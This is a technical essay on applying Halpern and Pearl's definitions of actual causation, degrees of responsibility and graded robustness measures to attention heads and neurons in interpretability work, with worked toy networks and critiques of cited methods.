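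To apply this definition to a real network, we first have to choose an outcome and the values that each component may take. The outcome must either happen or not, such as the model preferring "is" to "are". The choice of values matters because condition 2 requires only that some alternative value works. Since the residual stream is a sum, replacing almost any head's output with a large enough vector could reverse the choice of verb, and nearly every head would count as a cause. A causal model specifies the permitted values of each variable, so we can exclude such vectors, but the verdict then depends on what we permit. For example, patching in the value from a noun of the other number at head 7 in layer 13 of pythia-1b reversed the model's average preference, so permitting that value would make the head a cause without any witness. The head would not qualify in this way if the only permitted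 alternative were the mean value, which weakened the preference without reversing it.

### How the earlier versions differ

The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us set the variables in the witness to values they did not actually have. In the redundant network, if we set A2 to 0, y depends on A1. A1 is therefore a cause by itself under both versions, and so is A2.

This freedom would also make U a cause in the preempting network, since y depends on U once we set A1 to 0. To prevent this, the earlier versions add a test of sufficiency. The outcome must still occur when the candidate has its actual value and the witness has its new values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. U fails this test because, with U = 1 and A1 = 0, returning A2 to its actual value of 0 gives y = 0. Halpern's 2015 version doesn't need the test, because a witness that stays at its actual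 values can't change the outcome while the candidate is also at its actual value.

The 2005 version made the sufficiency test stricter in response to an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because we may suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2005 version requires the outcome to still occur when we make only some of the changes in the witness. If we change only C's action, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading isn't a cause. Similarly, a network could easily have a component that writes a signal for a later neuron that also needs a second signal. If the second signal never comes and another route produces the output, we wouldn't want to credit the first component with that output.

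Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions. The converse is false, and one of his examples shows why this matters for continuous activations. In his example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

- If 120 kilograms are needed to kill the fish, both companies are causes under every version, as in the conjunctive network.
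- If 50 are enough, the case is like the redundant network. The companies are separate causes under the earlier versions and a joint cause under the 2015 one.
- If 80 are needed, only A is a cause under the 2015 version, since A's 100 kilograms would have been enough without B. Under the earlier versions, B is a cause too if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100.

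Neurons that add to a shared total are like the companies, and their activations can usually take intermediate values. Under the earlier versions, small contributors would therefore often count as causes, because the outcome depends on them at some intermediate setting of the large ones. The 2015 version avoids this by allowing only values that occurred.

### Degrees of responsibility

So far a component either is or isn't a cause. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, introduces a degree of responsibility instead. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the component. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has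 a degree of 1. A component that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

The formula assumes the 2001 definition. The modified definition keeps every variable in the witness at its actual value, so k would always be 0. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a later form, 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| is the number in the witness. A component's score is the highest value this formula gives for any cause containing it. In the 11–0 election, any six voters together are a cause with an empty witness, so each voter's score is again 1/6.

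| Network and component | Status under the 2015 definition | 1/(k + 1) | Later form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: A1 or A2 | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Preempting: A1 | Cause, with A2 held at 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Preempting: U | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunctive: A1 or A2 | Cause, with no witness | 1 | 1 |

The two forms give the preempting component, A1, different scores. Chockler and Halpern's form counts only changes, and keeping A2 at 0 changes nothing, so A1 scores 1. The later form counts A2 as a member of the witness, so A1 scores only 1/2, the same as a redundant component.

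Chockler and Halpern give two values for Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle: 1/2 in their introduction and 1 in their fuller model. They explain that the answer depends on whether we accept a world in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly aimed rock still misses. If we rule that world out, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, and that one change lowers Suzy's degree of responsibility to 1/2.

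The same formula can be used with different counts for k. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) also gives 1/(k + 1), but k is the size of the smallest witness, so the preempting component's responsibility is again 1/2. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system for assigning responsibility when groups of AI agents cause harm. They use the later form and write that it recovers 1/(k + 1). It does so for redundancy, but not for preemption as Chockler and Halpern treat it.

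For neural networks, the older form seems preferable in cases of preemption because it is less sensitive to how finely we divide the backup. Suppose the backup is an MLP layer in which nine neurons respond to the ablation, and we must freeze all nine to expose the dependence. The later form gives the preempting component a responsibility of 1/2 if we treat the layer as one variable and 1/10 if we treat the neurons as separate variables, while the older form gives 1 either way. In cases of redundancy, both forms are sensitive to this choice, since switching off nine neurons counts as nine changes and switching off one layer counts as one.

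In both forms, a low score indicates fault tolerance. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a program that must eventually reach some condition and does so in three separate states. Each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the program would still meet its specification if any two of them failed. Similarly, a language model component with a degree of 1/3 may work perfectly well alongside two others that could each do the same job.

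### Direct effects as witnesses

Researchers who measure a component's direct effect already use witnesses, though they don't usually call them that. In Halpern's notation, W contains all the later components for a direct effect and is empty for a total effect. In the preempting network, ablating A1 has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1. Researchers who study backup heads in language models freeze those heads so that they can't compensate for the ablated component.

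The definition also permits every witness between these extremes, and sometimes only one of those works. Take the preempting network with the relay D, which copies A1, so that A2 = max(0, U − A1) and y = D + A2. There are three ways to ablate A1:

- If everything recomputes, D falls to 0, A2 rises to 1, and y stays at 1.
- If we freeze both later components, D stays at 1, A2 stays at 0, and y is again 1.
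- If we freeze only A2, D falls to 0 and y falls to 0.

A1 is therefore an actual cause, although its total and direct effects are both zero. A head could produce the same pattern if it acted through a later neuron and a backup head would take over if it were removed. Head 7 in layer 13 of Gemma 2B meets the first condition, because much of its effect on the verb passes through a later neuron. Freezing that neuron along with every other component would hide most of the head's effect.

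Freezing too much can also hide a dependence that plain ablation finds. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2001 that we follow one path from cause to effect and freeze everything off it. In Halpern's counterexample, A feeds both B and C, and either is enough for D. Removing A therefore removes D. But if we follow the path through B, we hold C at 1, so D still occurs without A. The path through C fails in the same way. Halpern's definition still counts A as a cause because it allows an empty witness, which means we can hold nothing fixed.

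The opposite error is to credit a component that should get no credit, and it is harder to avoid. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is an actual cause of survival under all three versions. Yet the antidote only neutralised poison that was added because of it. A network version needs two components, C and P, with P = C and y = 1 + C − P. When C is 1, P and y are also 1. Ablating C also sets P to 0, so y stays at 1, but if P is frozen at 1, ablating C lowers y to 0.

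Halpern would exclude this witness because it is less normal than what actually happened. In it, the assassin poisons the coffee without his reason for doing so. The corresponding network state has C = 0 and P = 1, which breaks the equation for P. But the witness that solved preemption also breaks an equation, since A2 stays at 0 even though A1 = 0 and U = 1 should set it to 1. If we excluded all such states, A1 would no longer be a cause of y = 1 under the 2015 definition. The minimal cause would be A1 and U together, so U, the idle backup's input, would get half the credit. People can rank situations by how normal they seem, but it is unclear how to rank combinations of activations. For now, someone who freezes a component has to argue that doing so reveals a real contribution instead of an artificial imbalance.

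### Computing every cause of a prediction

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute all the actual causes of a neural network's prediction under the 2015 definition. Their variables are yes-or-no features of the input, linked by known equations, and the network is a single fixed function from features to a score.

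Their running example is a loan applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network gives a default risk of 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. Changing "high expenses" lowers the score to 0.41, so that feature is a cause by itself. Changing "negative cashflow" doesn't bring the score below the threshold, because for this applicant that change switches on unsecured exposure. If we make the same change but hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, the score falls below the threshold, so negative cashflow is a cause too. Unsecured exposure behaves much like A2 in the preempting network.

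In an exhaustive search, each feature can belong to the candidate cause, stay frozen in the witness, or follow its equation. These three roles give about 3ⁿ combinations for n features. Strobel and colleagues reduce the work by leaving some roles undecided and calculating the range that must contain the network's score. The method, called bound propagation, passes an interval instead of a single number through each equation and layer. If the whole range is above the threshold, none of the undecided combinations can change the prediction, so the algorithm discards them all. If the whole range is below it, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise the algorithm decides one more feature's role and tries again. It is guaranteed to find every minimal cause, along with a smallest witness for each.

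In tests on artificial problems with a 180-second limit, every run with up to 28 variables (about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations) finished. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables and all of them at 34, while brute force finished only up to 20. In a test with 10 variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8160 hidden units had little effect on the running time. More than two-thirds of the completed runs had several minimal causes, so an explanation that names only one will often omit others that are just as good.

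Strobel and colleagues studied a network trained to flag households in the US food assistance programme for a review of their benefits. When they ignored the dependencies between inputs and let each input vary separately, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious. The 14.9% figure assumes that the equations they derived from the programme's regulations are correct. Components inside a network would not require this assumption, because the weights determine their equations exactly.

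But Strobel and colleagues explain outputs by inputs. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) does the same for image classifiers. It has one variable per pixel, visible or hidden, and looks for a smallest set of pixels that is enough to keep the classification. The method switches off activations inside the network, but only those that correspond to hidden pixels, to hide those pixels without painting over them. In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) also scores a classifier's input features, using 1/(k + 1), and notes that this needs no access to the classifier's internals.

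Bertossi also applies the same score to internal parts in one small example, a faulty logic circuit. An AND gate and a separate input feed an OR gate. The separate input is 1, so the output should be 1, but it is 0. A broken OR gate would explain the fault and a broken AND gate would not, so the OR gate's degree of responsibility is 1 and the AND gate's is 0. The theory allows us to treat attention heads in the same way, but their number would be an obstacle.

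### The size of the search

For a single attention head in pythia-1b, each subset of the other 127 heads is a possible witness, which gives 2¹²⁷ candidates. Halpern proves that deciding whether one variable is an actual cause is NP-complete. A proposed witness is therefore quick to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case.

His proof shows that the difficulty comes from choosing which variables to freeze. He starts with the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. He then builds a model in which every variable of the formula is at 0 and would switch to 1 if the candidate cause did. When the candidate switches to 1, the variables we freeze stay at 0 and the rest become 1, so choosing a witness is the same as choosing an assignment. Finding a witness that changes the outcome therefore means finding an assignment that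 satisfies the formula.

The degree of responsibility is even harder to compute, because we have to find the smallest cause and witness. Under the 2015 definition, Alechina and colleagues place this problem one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) reaches a similar result for single variables under the 2005 definition.

These results describe the worst case, and the structure of a network can make the search easier. Under the 2015 definition, freezing a component makes a difference only if it would otherwise have changed. Ablating a head can't change earlier heads or others in its own layer, so they never need to be in the witness. Counting layers from 0, only two layers, with 16 heads in total, follow head 7 in layer 13, which leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible witnesses made of heads. A computer could try them all on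 one prompt. But a head in the first layer has 120 later heads, too many to search exhaustively, and including neurons makes the search infeasible for almost any component.

The signs of the connections also matter. Suppose that every connection in some part of a network is positive, so that lowering one component can only lower others. Freezing a component at its original value then keeps it at least as high as it would otherwise be, which can only help preserve the output. The best witness is therefore always the empty one, with nothing frozen, and the causes are the smallest sets whose joint ablation removes the output. Alechina and colleagues prove that in such models, which they call monotone, we can check a proposed cause in polynomial time, although computing the degree of responsibility remains NP-complete. If each variable also requires all of its inputs, as in the conjunctive network,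 both problems are easy.

Witnesses are therefore needed only where one component suppresses another, as A1 suppresses A2. A practical search could start by freezing the components that become more active after an ablation. Finding one witness that works proves that the ablated component is a cause. If none of the tested witnesses works, the component may still be a cause, because an untested one might work.

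Condition 2 is also easy to satisfy, especially in large networks, because it requires only one successful witness, however many fail. With 65,536 possible witnesses, a head that barely matters could pass because some unusual combination of frozen heads brings the model close to giving two verbs equal probability. Averaging a component's effect over witnesses, instead of searching for one that works, would be less vulnerable to such accidents.

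### Neurons or heads

The objection that seems most serious for interpretability comes from Halpern's own work. Whether something is an actual cause depends on which variables the model contains, and the redundant and preempting networks show how easily the answer changes. Start with the redundant network and add a neuron N that is active only when A2 is active without A1:

- N = max(0, A2 − A1)
- y = A1 + N

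When A1 and A2 can only be 0 or 1, this gives the same output as min(1, A1 + A2) for every combination, but it is the preempting network with different labels. A1 is a cause by itself, with N as the witness, and A2 is not part of any cause. Halpern makes the same change to a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match. With a variable for "match but no lightning", only the lightning is a cause. If he adds variables for match only, lightning only and both, the lightning and the match are each a cause by themselves.

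In a story, the modeller invents variables like N. In a network, N either exists or it doesn't, but researchers still choose which components to include in their causal model. Suppose that A1 and A2 are attention heads and N is a neuron in a later MLP layer. A researcher who uses only heads as variables has nothing to hold fixed and finds that the heads are a joint cause, each with a degree of 1/2. A researcher who also includes neurons finds that A1 was the cause, and A2's degree falls to 0. Each result is correct for the causal model used, although both models describe the same network.

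Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that adding variables to a model can forever alternate the verdict on whether one event caused another, even if every new variable leaves the relations among the old ones intact. The construction starts with two unrelated events, C = 1 and E = 1, so C is initially not a cause of E.

1. Add a variable X, which is actually 1, and let E fail if C and X are both 0. Under the 2005 definition C is now a cause, because E depends on C once we set X to 0.
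2. Add a variable Y that copies X. E now fails if C, X and Y are all 0, and also if C is 1 while X and Y differ. To expose C we must set X and Y to 0. But if we then return X alone to its actual value, X and Y differ and E fails even with C in place. C therefore fails the sufficiency test and is no longer a cause.
3. Add another variable like X, then another like Y, and so on.

The theorem concerns the 2005 definition, and its witnesses set variables to values that did not occur. Under the 2015 definition, C is never a cause by itself in this sequence, because holding X at 1 does not reveal any dependence on C. After the first step, however, C and X together are a cause, so C is part of one. After the second, X is a cause by itself, since we can set it to 0 while holding Y at 1, and the minimality condition excludes C. The verdict on C therefore still alternates if we count parts of causes,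 as we must in order to credit redundant components at all.

Halpern finds the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters much in practice. A child who believes that throwing a rock breaks a bottle may later learn that the rock has to hit it, and the child's causal judgements should change with this knowledge. Few further discoveries should change them, because most would be relevant only in very unusual circumstances. He supports this with a second theorem, which shows that if it is abnormal for the added variables to depart from their equations, adding them can stop a single variable from being a cause but can't turn one that isn't a cause into one that is.

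He acknowledges that the assumption is strong. Here it would rule out holding N at 0 while ablating A1, which is such a departure, and the 2015 definition requires that witness to count the preempting component as a cause. The rule would make verdicts stable, but it would also remove the main advantage that witnesses have over plain ablation.

*Causes and Explanations* gives a bolder reply, calling the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". On this view, people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model better represents what they care about, as lawyers often do. Halpern usefully adds that including a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it. This restriction excludes many artificial variables from a network, but it allows heads, neurons, whole layers, and any direction in the residual stream that a researcher can alter separately.

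A claim that a head was an actual cause is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the other variables and the witness. Du and Chen face a similar problem because agents could split one instruction into many messages, so they merge such messages by author before scoring. Neural networks have no equally natural basis for merging variables. A reasonable check is to repeat the analysis with the neurons between two heads included, because a suppressing connection through one of those neurons can make what looked like redundancy a case of preemption.

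## The case for graded robustness

One working witness is enough to make a component an actual cause, however odd the frozen state is. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this leaves out with two versions of a story. In the first, a man drops a lit match beside a fuel pump, and the petrol station burns down. In the second, he drops it two hundred feet away and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts the fire there. The fire depends on the match both times, but most of us would hold the man more responsible in the first version, because the second fire needed a fluke. A graded view of causation tries to measure this difference by rating a cause on its robustness, which is the share of backgrounds, suitably weighted, in which the cause still has its effect.

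### Sensitive and stable causes

In a 1986 postscript to *Causation*, Lewis describes a case in which he writes a strong letter of recommendation, and the candidate gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The rival takes a post elsewhere, marries there and has children, who eventually die. Their deaths depend on the letter, since without it they would never have been born. But nobody would say that Lewis killed them, because the dependence runs through so many accidents that almost any change of circumstances would have broken it. Causation of this kind is called sensitive, whereas shooting someone at close range is an insensitive cause of death, because the shot would kill the victim in nearly any circumstances.

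The philosopher James Woodward developed the idea in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) and related work. He distinguishes invariance, which concerns changes to the cause, from stability, which concerns changes to everything else. A spring's extension is proportional to the force on it up to some limit, so the relation is invariant over that range of forces. If the same relation holds in hot and cold rooms, it is also stable. For an attention head that carries a noun's grammatical number, we could test invariance by scaling the head's output up and down, and stability by changing the sentence or the other heads.

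People seem to care about stability. *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) reports three experiments in which participants were more willing to endorse causal and explanatory claims when the relation was stable, even when its overall strength was the same. For example, a drug that helps 60% of patients in every climate is more stable than one that helps 90% in hot countries and 30% in cold ones, though both average 60% across the two climates. The experiments also suggested that people regard stable relations as better guides to action. These findings about how people use the word "cause" don't settle what a measure for neural networks should track, but researchers who want to steer a model presumably also want relations that hold across contexts.

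*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) also grades causation, but does so by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. In one of its examples, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and the flowers die. The death depends on the weather and on the neighbour in the same way, but several philosophers count only the weather as a cause, and others disagree. Counterfactuals alone can't explain why anyone would treat the two differently, or why philosophers disagree about it. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore use the normality ranking to compare causes. One event can then be more of a cause than another, and the event we call "the" cause is the one graded highest. People who agree on all the counterfactuals can still disagree about causes if they rank the worlds differently.

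Their account produces an order without numbers, and they deliberately leave open what makes a world normal. For a language model, we could weight each combination of activations by how often it occurs on ordinary text. This would give the weights an objective basis, but frequency alone would give no weight to the one witness we need, because no input produces the state that exposes A1 as a cause in the preempting network.

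### Three meanings of "robust"

We need to separate three uses of "robust" before quantifying robustness. A causal relation is robust if the cause still has its effect when background conditions vary. An outcome is robust if it still occurs when one of its causes is removed. An estimate is robust if different methods, such as zero ablation and mean ablation of an attention head, give similar results.

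Only the robustness of the causal relation measures responsibility. The outcome can be robust even when the causal relation is fragile. In the redundant network, the output survives the ablation of A1 because A2 is enough without it, so a model's robustness to ablating one head may be due to its other heads. Agreement between methods supports the measurement but doesn't show that the effect is robust, since two methods can agree perfectly that a component's effect is fragile.

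### Sufficiency and dependence

A claim that a component C caused an outcome means that the outcome happens when C keeps its value from the run, c, and doesn't happen when C takes an alternative value, c′. Each of these conditions can hold in many backgrounds or in few, which suggests giving each its own score.

- Sufficiency is the share of backgrounds in which the outcome holds when C = c.
- Dependence is the share of backgrounds in which the outcome holds when C = c and fails when C = c′.

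Dependence can't exceed sufficiency. The gap between them is the share of backgrounds in which the outcome happens whatever C does.

We can work these out for the three small networks, where the outcome is y = 1. The background is the other root unit (a unit that no other unit feeds into), which we set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The roots are A1 and A2 in the redundant and conjunctive networks, and A1 and U in the preempting network, where A2 follows its equation.

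| Network and component | Sufficiency | Dependence | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: A1 or A2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conjunctive: A1 or A2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Preempting: A1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Preempting: U | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the redundant network, A1 = 1 gives y = 1 whatever A2 is, so A1's sufficiency is 1. The output depends on A1 only when A2 = 0, which is half the time, so its dependence score is 1/2. In the conjunctive network, A1 = 1 gives y = 1 only when A2 = 1, and the output depends on A1 only in that case, so both scores are 1/2. Averaging dependence over backgrounds therefore detects the redundant components that single ablation misses, and sufficiency distinguishes them from conjunctive ones.

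The dependence score also puts ablation and denoising at opposite ends of one scale. Suppose the other unit is on with probability p. Dependence is then 1 − p in the redundant network and p in the conjunctive one. At p = 1 the background is the same as in the original run, and we recover the ablation scores of 0 and 1. At p = 0 the background is fully corrupted, and we recover the denoising scores of 1 and 0. Setting p = 1/2 averages the two scores for each network.

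The Shapley value does the same thing here. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. We add the players one at a time, note how much each one raises the total on joining, and average over every possible order. In a network, joining means going from 0 to the value in the run. With two components there are two orders, so

The Shapley value of A1 is the average of the effect of restoring A1 when A2 is off and the effect of restoring A1 when A2 is on.

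For the redundant network this is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1/2, and for the conjunctive network it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 1/2. Both values must be 1/2 because Shapley values always add up to the total (here 1) and treat symmetrical players equally. The average discards the only difference between the two networks, the interaction effect (the noising effect minus the denoising effect), which is −1 in the redundant network and +1 in the conjunctive one.

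The gap between the scores grows with the number of components. If n components are each sufficient, the Shapley value of each is 1/n, which is also its degree of responsibility. Its dependence is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, since all the others have to be off. With ten components, the scores are 1/10 and 1/512, although nothing about the component itself has changed. The dependence score is this low mostly because the others are assumed to be on or off independently, and real components that respond to the same feature of the text will often be on together.

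Plain averaging fails in cases of preemption. Like Lewis's test of influence, it doesn't distinguish A1 from U, so U gets as much credit as A1 even though U did nothing in this run. Holding A2 at its actual value of 0 corrects this. The output then equals A1, so A1 has sufficiency 1 and dependence 1, while U has dependence 0. U's sufficiency is still 1/2 because A1 is on in half the backgrounds. A graded score that handles preemption therefore has to use Halpern and Pearl's witnesses.

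### An average over witnesses

Urbaniak and colleagues combine the two in a method they call probabilistic causal impact. Halpern's definition counts a component as a cause if some witness exposes a dependence, whereas they measure how often a randomly chosen witness does. The user supplies a causal model, a distribution over which candidate causes to change together and which other variables to freeze, a distribution over alternative values, and a rule for scoring the results.

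1. Sample the model's random noise.
2. Sample a set of candidate causes that includes the one of interest, and a witness set.
3. Sample alternative values for the candidates.
4. Run the model with the candidates at their actual values and the witness frozen at its actual values.
5. Run it again with the same noise and the same frozen witness, but with the candidates at their alternative values.
6. For a yes-or-no outcome, score 1 if the outcome holds in the first run and fails in the second, and 0 otherwise.

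A component's score is the average over many draws, scaled by how often the sampling includes the component. For a numerical outcome, the rule in step 6 can be the output's distance from the actual outcome in the second run minus its distance in the first. A component then scores highly if changing it moves the output far from the actual outcome and keeping it unchanged keeps the output close.

A simplified version is easy to apply to the small networks. It changes one component at a time and gives every other component an even chance of being frozen at its value in the run. Roots that aren't frozen are 0 or 1 with equal probability, as before. In the redundant network, A2 is on with probability 3/4, so the dependence on A1 is 1/4. In the conjunctive network it is 3/4 by the same reasoning. In the preempting network, the output always depends on A1 when A2 is frozen, but only if U is off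 when A2 is free, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8. For U the calculation is ½ × 0 + ½ × ¼ = 1/8.

A conjunctive component now scores 3/4, a preempting one 5/8, a redundant one 1/4 and the root of an idle backup 1/8. That order seems to me a sensible ranking of responsibility for a run, but the exact values come from the even chance of freezing, which has no deeper justification. The redundant component would drop to 0 if we froze everything, and A1 and U would tie again if we froze nothing.

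### The Old Boys' Club Bank

Urbaniak and colleagues explain their method with an imaginary bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Being a man wouldn't have helped her, because she would have failed the credit check, and good credit wouldn't have helped either, because the bank wouldn't have checked it. This is the preempting network again, with "Alice is a woman" as A1, "Alice has bad credit" as U and "Alice failed a credit check" as A2. If we hold A2 at its actual value, "no", and change her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the rejection, and her credit is not.

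In the scored version, the bank is less consistent. It checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5% of the time, and women who pass are refused 10% of the time. The table gives each feature's score for Alice's rejection.

| Method | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, for someone like Alice | 0.045 | 0.180 |
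| SHAP (Shapley values for a model's input features) | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Causal impact without a witness | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Causal impact with "failed check" as a possible witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Pearl's measure is the probability that the outcome would occur with the feature as it is and would not occur with the feature changed. A man with Alice's credit would get the loan with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and a woman with good credit would get it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Both figures are correct, and they put the emphasis on the wrong feature. Only the last row ranks Alice's gender above her credit. (The totals in that row are two-thirds of what the paper's own definition gives, 0.394 and 0.298, apparently because the worked calculation counts the chance of sampling the feature twice. The ranking is unaffected.)

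The margin is surprisingly narrow, given that the bank most probably never looked at Alice's credit. It is narrow because a third of the sets sampled in step 2 contain both features, and changing both together usually gets Alice the loan, which adds equally to both scores. About 90% of credit's score comes from these joint changes. If we change one feature at a time, with the witness frozen half the time, changing gender reverses the rejection in 37.8% of draws and changing credit does so in 9%. Urbaniak and colleagues note that changing single features makes scores easier to explain, and they recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same with larger sets. The problem could be much worse with attention heads, since every sampled set containing both an idle head and an important one would add to the idle head's score.

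### The weak poison

Their second example comes from Pearl. A traveller in the desert has two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen, and the other, unaware of this, shoots a hole in it. Either he drinks first and dies of cyanide, or the canteen empties first and he dies of thirst. Pearl's measure is the probability, given the evidence, that something was an actual cause. If an autopsy finds cyanide, the poisoner scores 1 and the shooter 0. If it finds none, the scores swap.

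Urbaniak and colleagues then weaken the poison so that it kills only 10% of the time. They want the poisoner's responsibility to fall even when the poison did kill, and an enemy with a reliable method to score higher than one with an unreliable one. Pearl's measure meets neither requirement, because it still gives 1 to whichever enemy's method worked. Urbaniak and colleagues' own scores are as follows.

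| Version and cause of death | Poisoner | Shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cyanide | 1/3 | 5/24 |
| Original, thirst | 5/24 | 1/3 |
| Weak poison, cyanide | 5/24 | 7/48 |
| Weak poison, thirst | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The poisoner's score of 1/3 in the first row illustrates the averaging. There are two possible witnesses, "cyanide acts" and "thirst acts". The method freezes neither with probability 1/3, each one alone with probability 1/6, and both with probability 1/3. If it freezes neither, removing the poison saves the traveller only when the shooter also fails to act, which happens in half the draws. If it freezes only "thirst acts", at "no", removing the poison always saves him. If it freezes "cyanide acts" at "yes", with or without "thirst acts", removing the poison never saves him. The score is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/3.

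The scores move in the intended directions, but I doubt that the first change has much to do with reliability. The poisoner drops from 1/3 to 5/24 because the weak version has an extra variable, "the cyanide was fatal", which can also serve as a witness. The additional witness sets reduce the weight of the one that shows his causal role most clearly. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that the drop comes from the weights and that the poison's sufficiency is 1 in both versions. The 10% figure doesn't enter the calculation, because the autopsy has already established that this dose was fatal. A poison that always killed would also score 5/24 if the model had the extra variable. So the score depends on which variables the model contains, a problem that Halpern also found with verdicts about actual causes. In a network, splitting one layer into several components could lower an earlier head's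 score in the same way.

The shooter's rise to 1/2 reflects a real difference. When the traveller dies of thirst and the weak dose would not have killed him, there is no backup cause of death, so removing the shooter saves him far more often.

The idle enemy's credit is less secure. Urbaniak and colleagues describe the two runs in each draw as sharing the other enemy's action. Under that assumption, the equations give the idle enemy a score of 1/6 in the original case, not the reported 5/24. They give the poisoner in the last row 0, not the reported 1/8, and 0 looks like the better answer because that poison could not have killed the traveller. The reported figures match the equations only if the other enemy's action can differ between the two runs.

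### The archetype checks

These stories have no measured ground truth, so Urbaniak and colleagues also built an artificial model in which they knew every variable's role. Its outcome is the sum of three parts:

- 5L₁ + 10L₂, in which both variables simply add to the outcome;
- the larger of 5O₁ and 5O₂, a form of redundancy in which the smaller variable has no effect at the margin;
- 5P, but only when L₂ is within 0.674 of zero, so that L₂ can shut P off.

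A sixth variable, D, has no effect. The researchers subtracted D's score from the others to remove the noise that every variable picks up when others change at the same time. They then examined two cases, one with P shut off and O₁ close to O₂, and one with P active and a clear winner between O₁ and O₂. With 20,000 samples, they calculated that a score had to exceed 0.151 to stand out from sampling error.

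All ten listed checks passed. L₂, which has the largest coefficient, was the most necessary variable in both cases. The larger O variable was more sufficient than the smaller one, by 0.35 when the two were close and by 0.53 when they were far apart. P scored below the threshold when shut off (0.112) and above it when active (0.250).

The paper considered twelve checks, and the two that missed the threshold both concern P. P's score rose by 0.139 from one case to the other, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.081 to 0.365, so the true rise could well be zero. Two noisy scores can fall on opposite sides of a threshold even when the true values are the same, so the two checks on P that passed don't establish a rise, although the paper argues that they do. The checks support the method much better on redundancy than on preemption, which was already the harder case.

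### Actual causes and diluted witnesses

The link to Halpern's definition is firmer because it has been proved. For a fixed state of the noise, a set of variables has a positive score under at least one witness exactly when the outcome occurred and some witness makes the outcome depend on the set. If we discard every set that contains a smaller positive-scoring set, the remaining sets are exactly the actual causes under the 2015 definition, so averaging loses no actual cause in principle.

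The proof requires every permitted combination of causes and witnesses, and every alternative value, to have some chance of being selected. It also requires that no candidate cause is completely determined by the other candidates. Including every component of a transformer as a candidate would violate this second condition, because on a fixed input the earlier components determine each later one. Limiting the candidates to heads in a single layer would satisfy it, with later components serving only as witnesses.

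A positive score can still be too small to notice. Suppose ten backups would each replace an ablated head, and each has an even chance of being frozen. All ten are frozen together in 1 draw out of 1024, so the head's score could be about 0.001 even though it is an actual cause and alone produced the output. We would expect about 20 of 20,000 draws to reveal it. Urbaniak and colleagues call this dilution the main risk of their method, and they concede that in the worst case, where only one witness set works, finding it by sampling takes as many runs as trying them all.

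They suggest that sampling may still work, because freezing a variable that the ablation doesn't affect changes nothing. If there are m such variables, each working witness belongs to a family of 2ᵐ that all work. They leave open whether this makes sampling practical in general or only in models where an ablation affects few of the other variables. In the example above, freezing unrelated heads makes no difference, so only the ten backups matter. But we need to know which components are relevant to choose a distribution that favours them. In a network, the components that respond to an ablation are the natural place to start, as in the search for actual causes.

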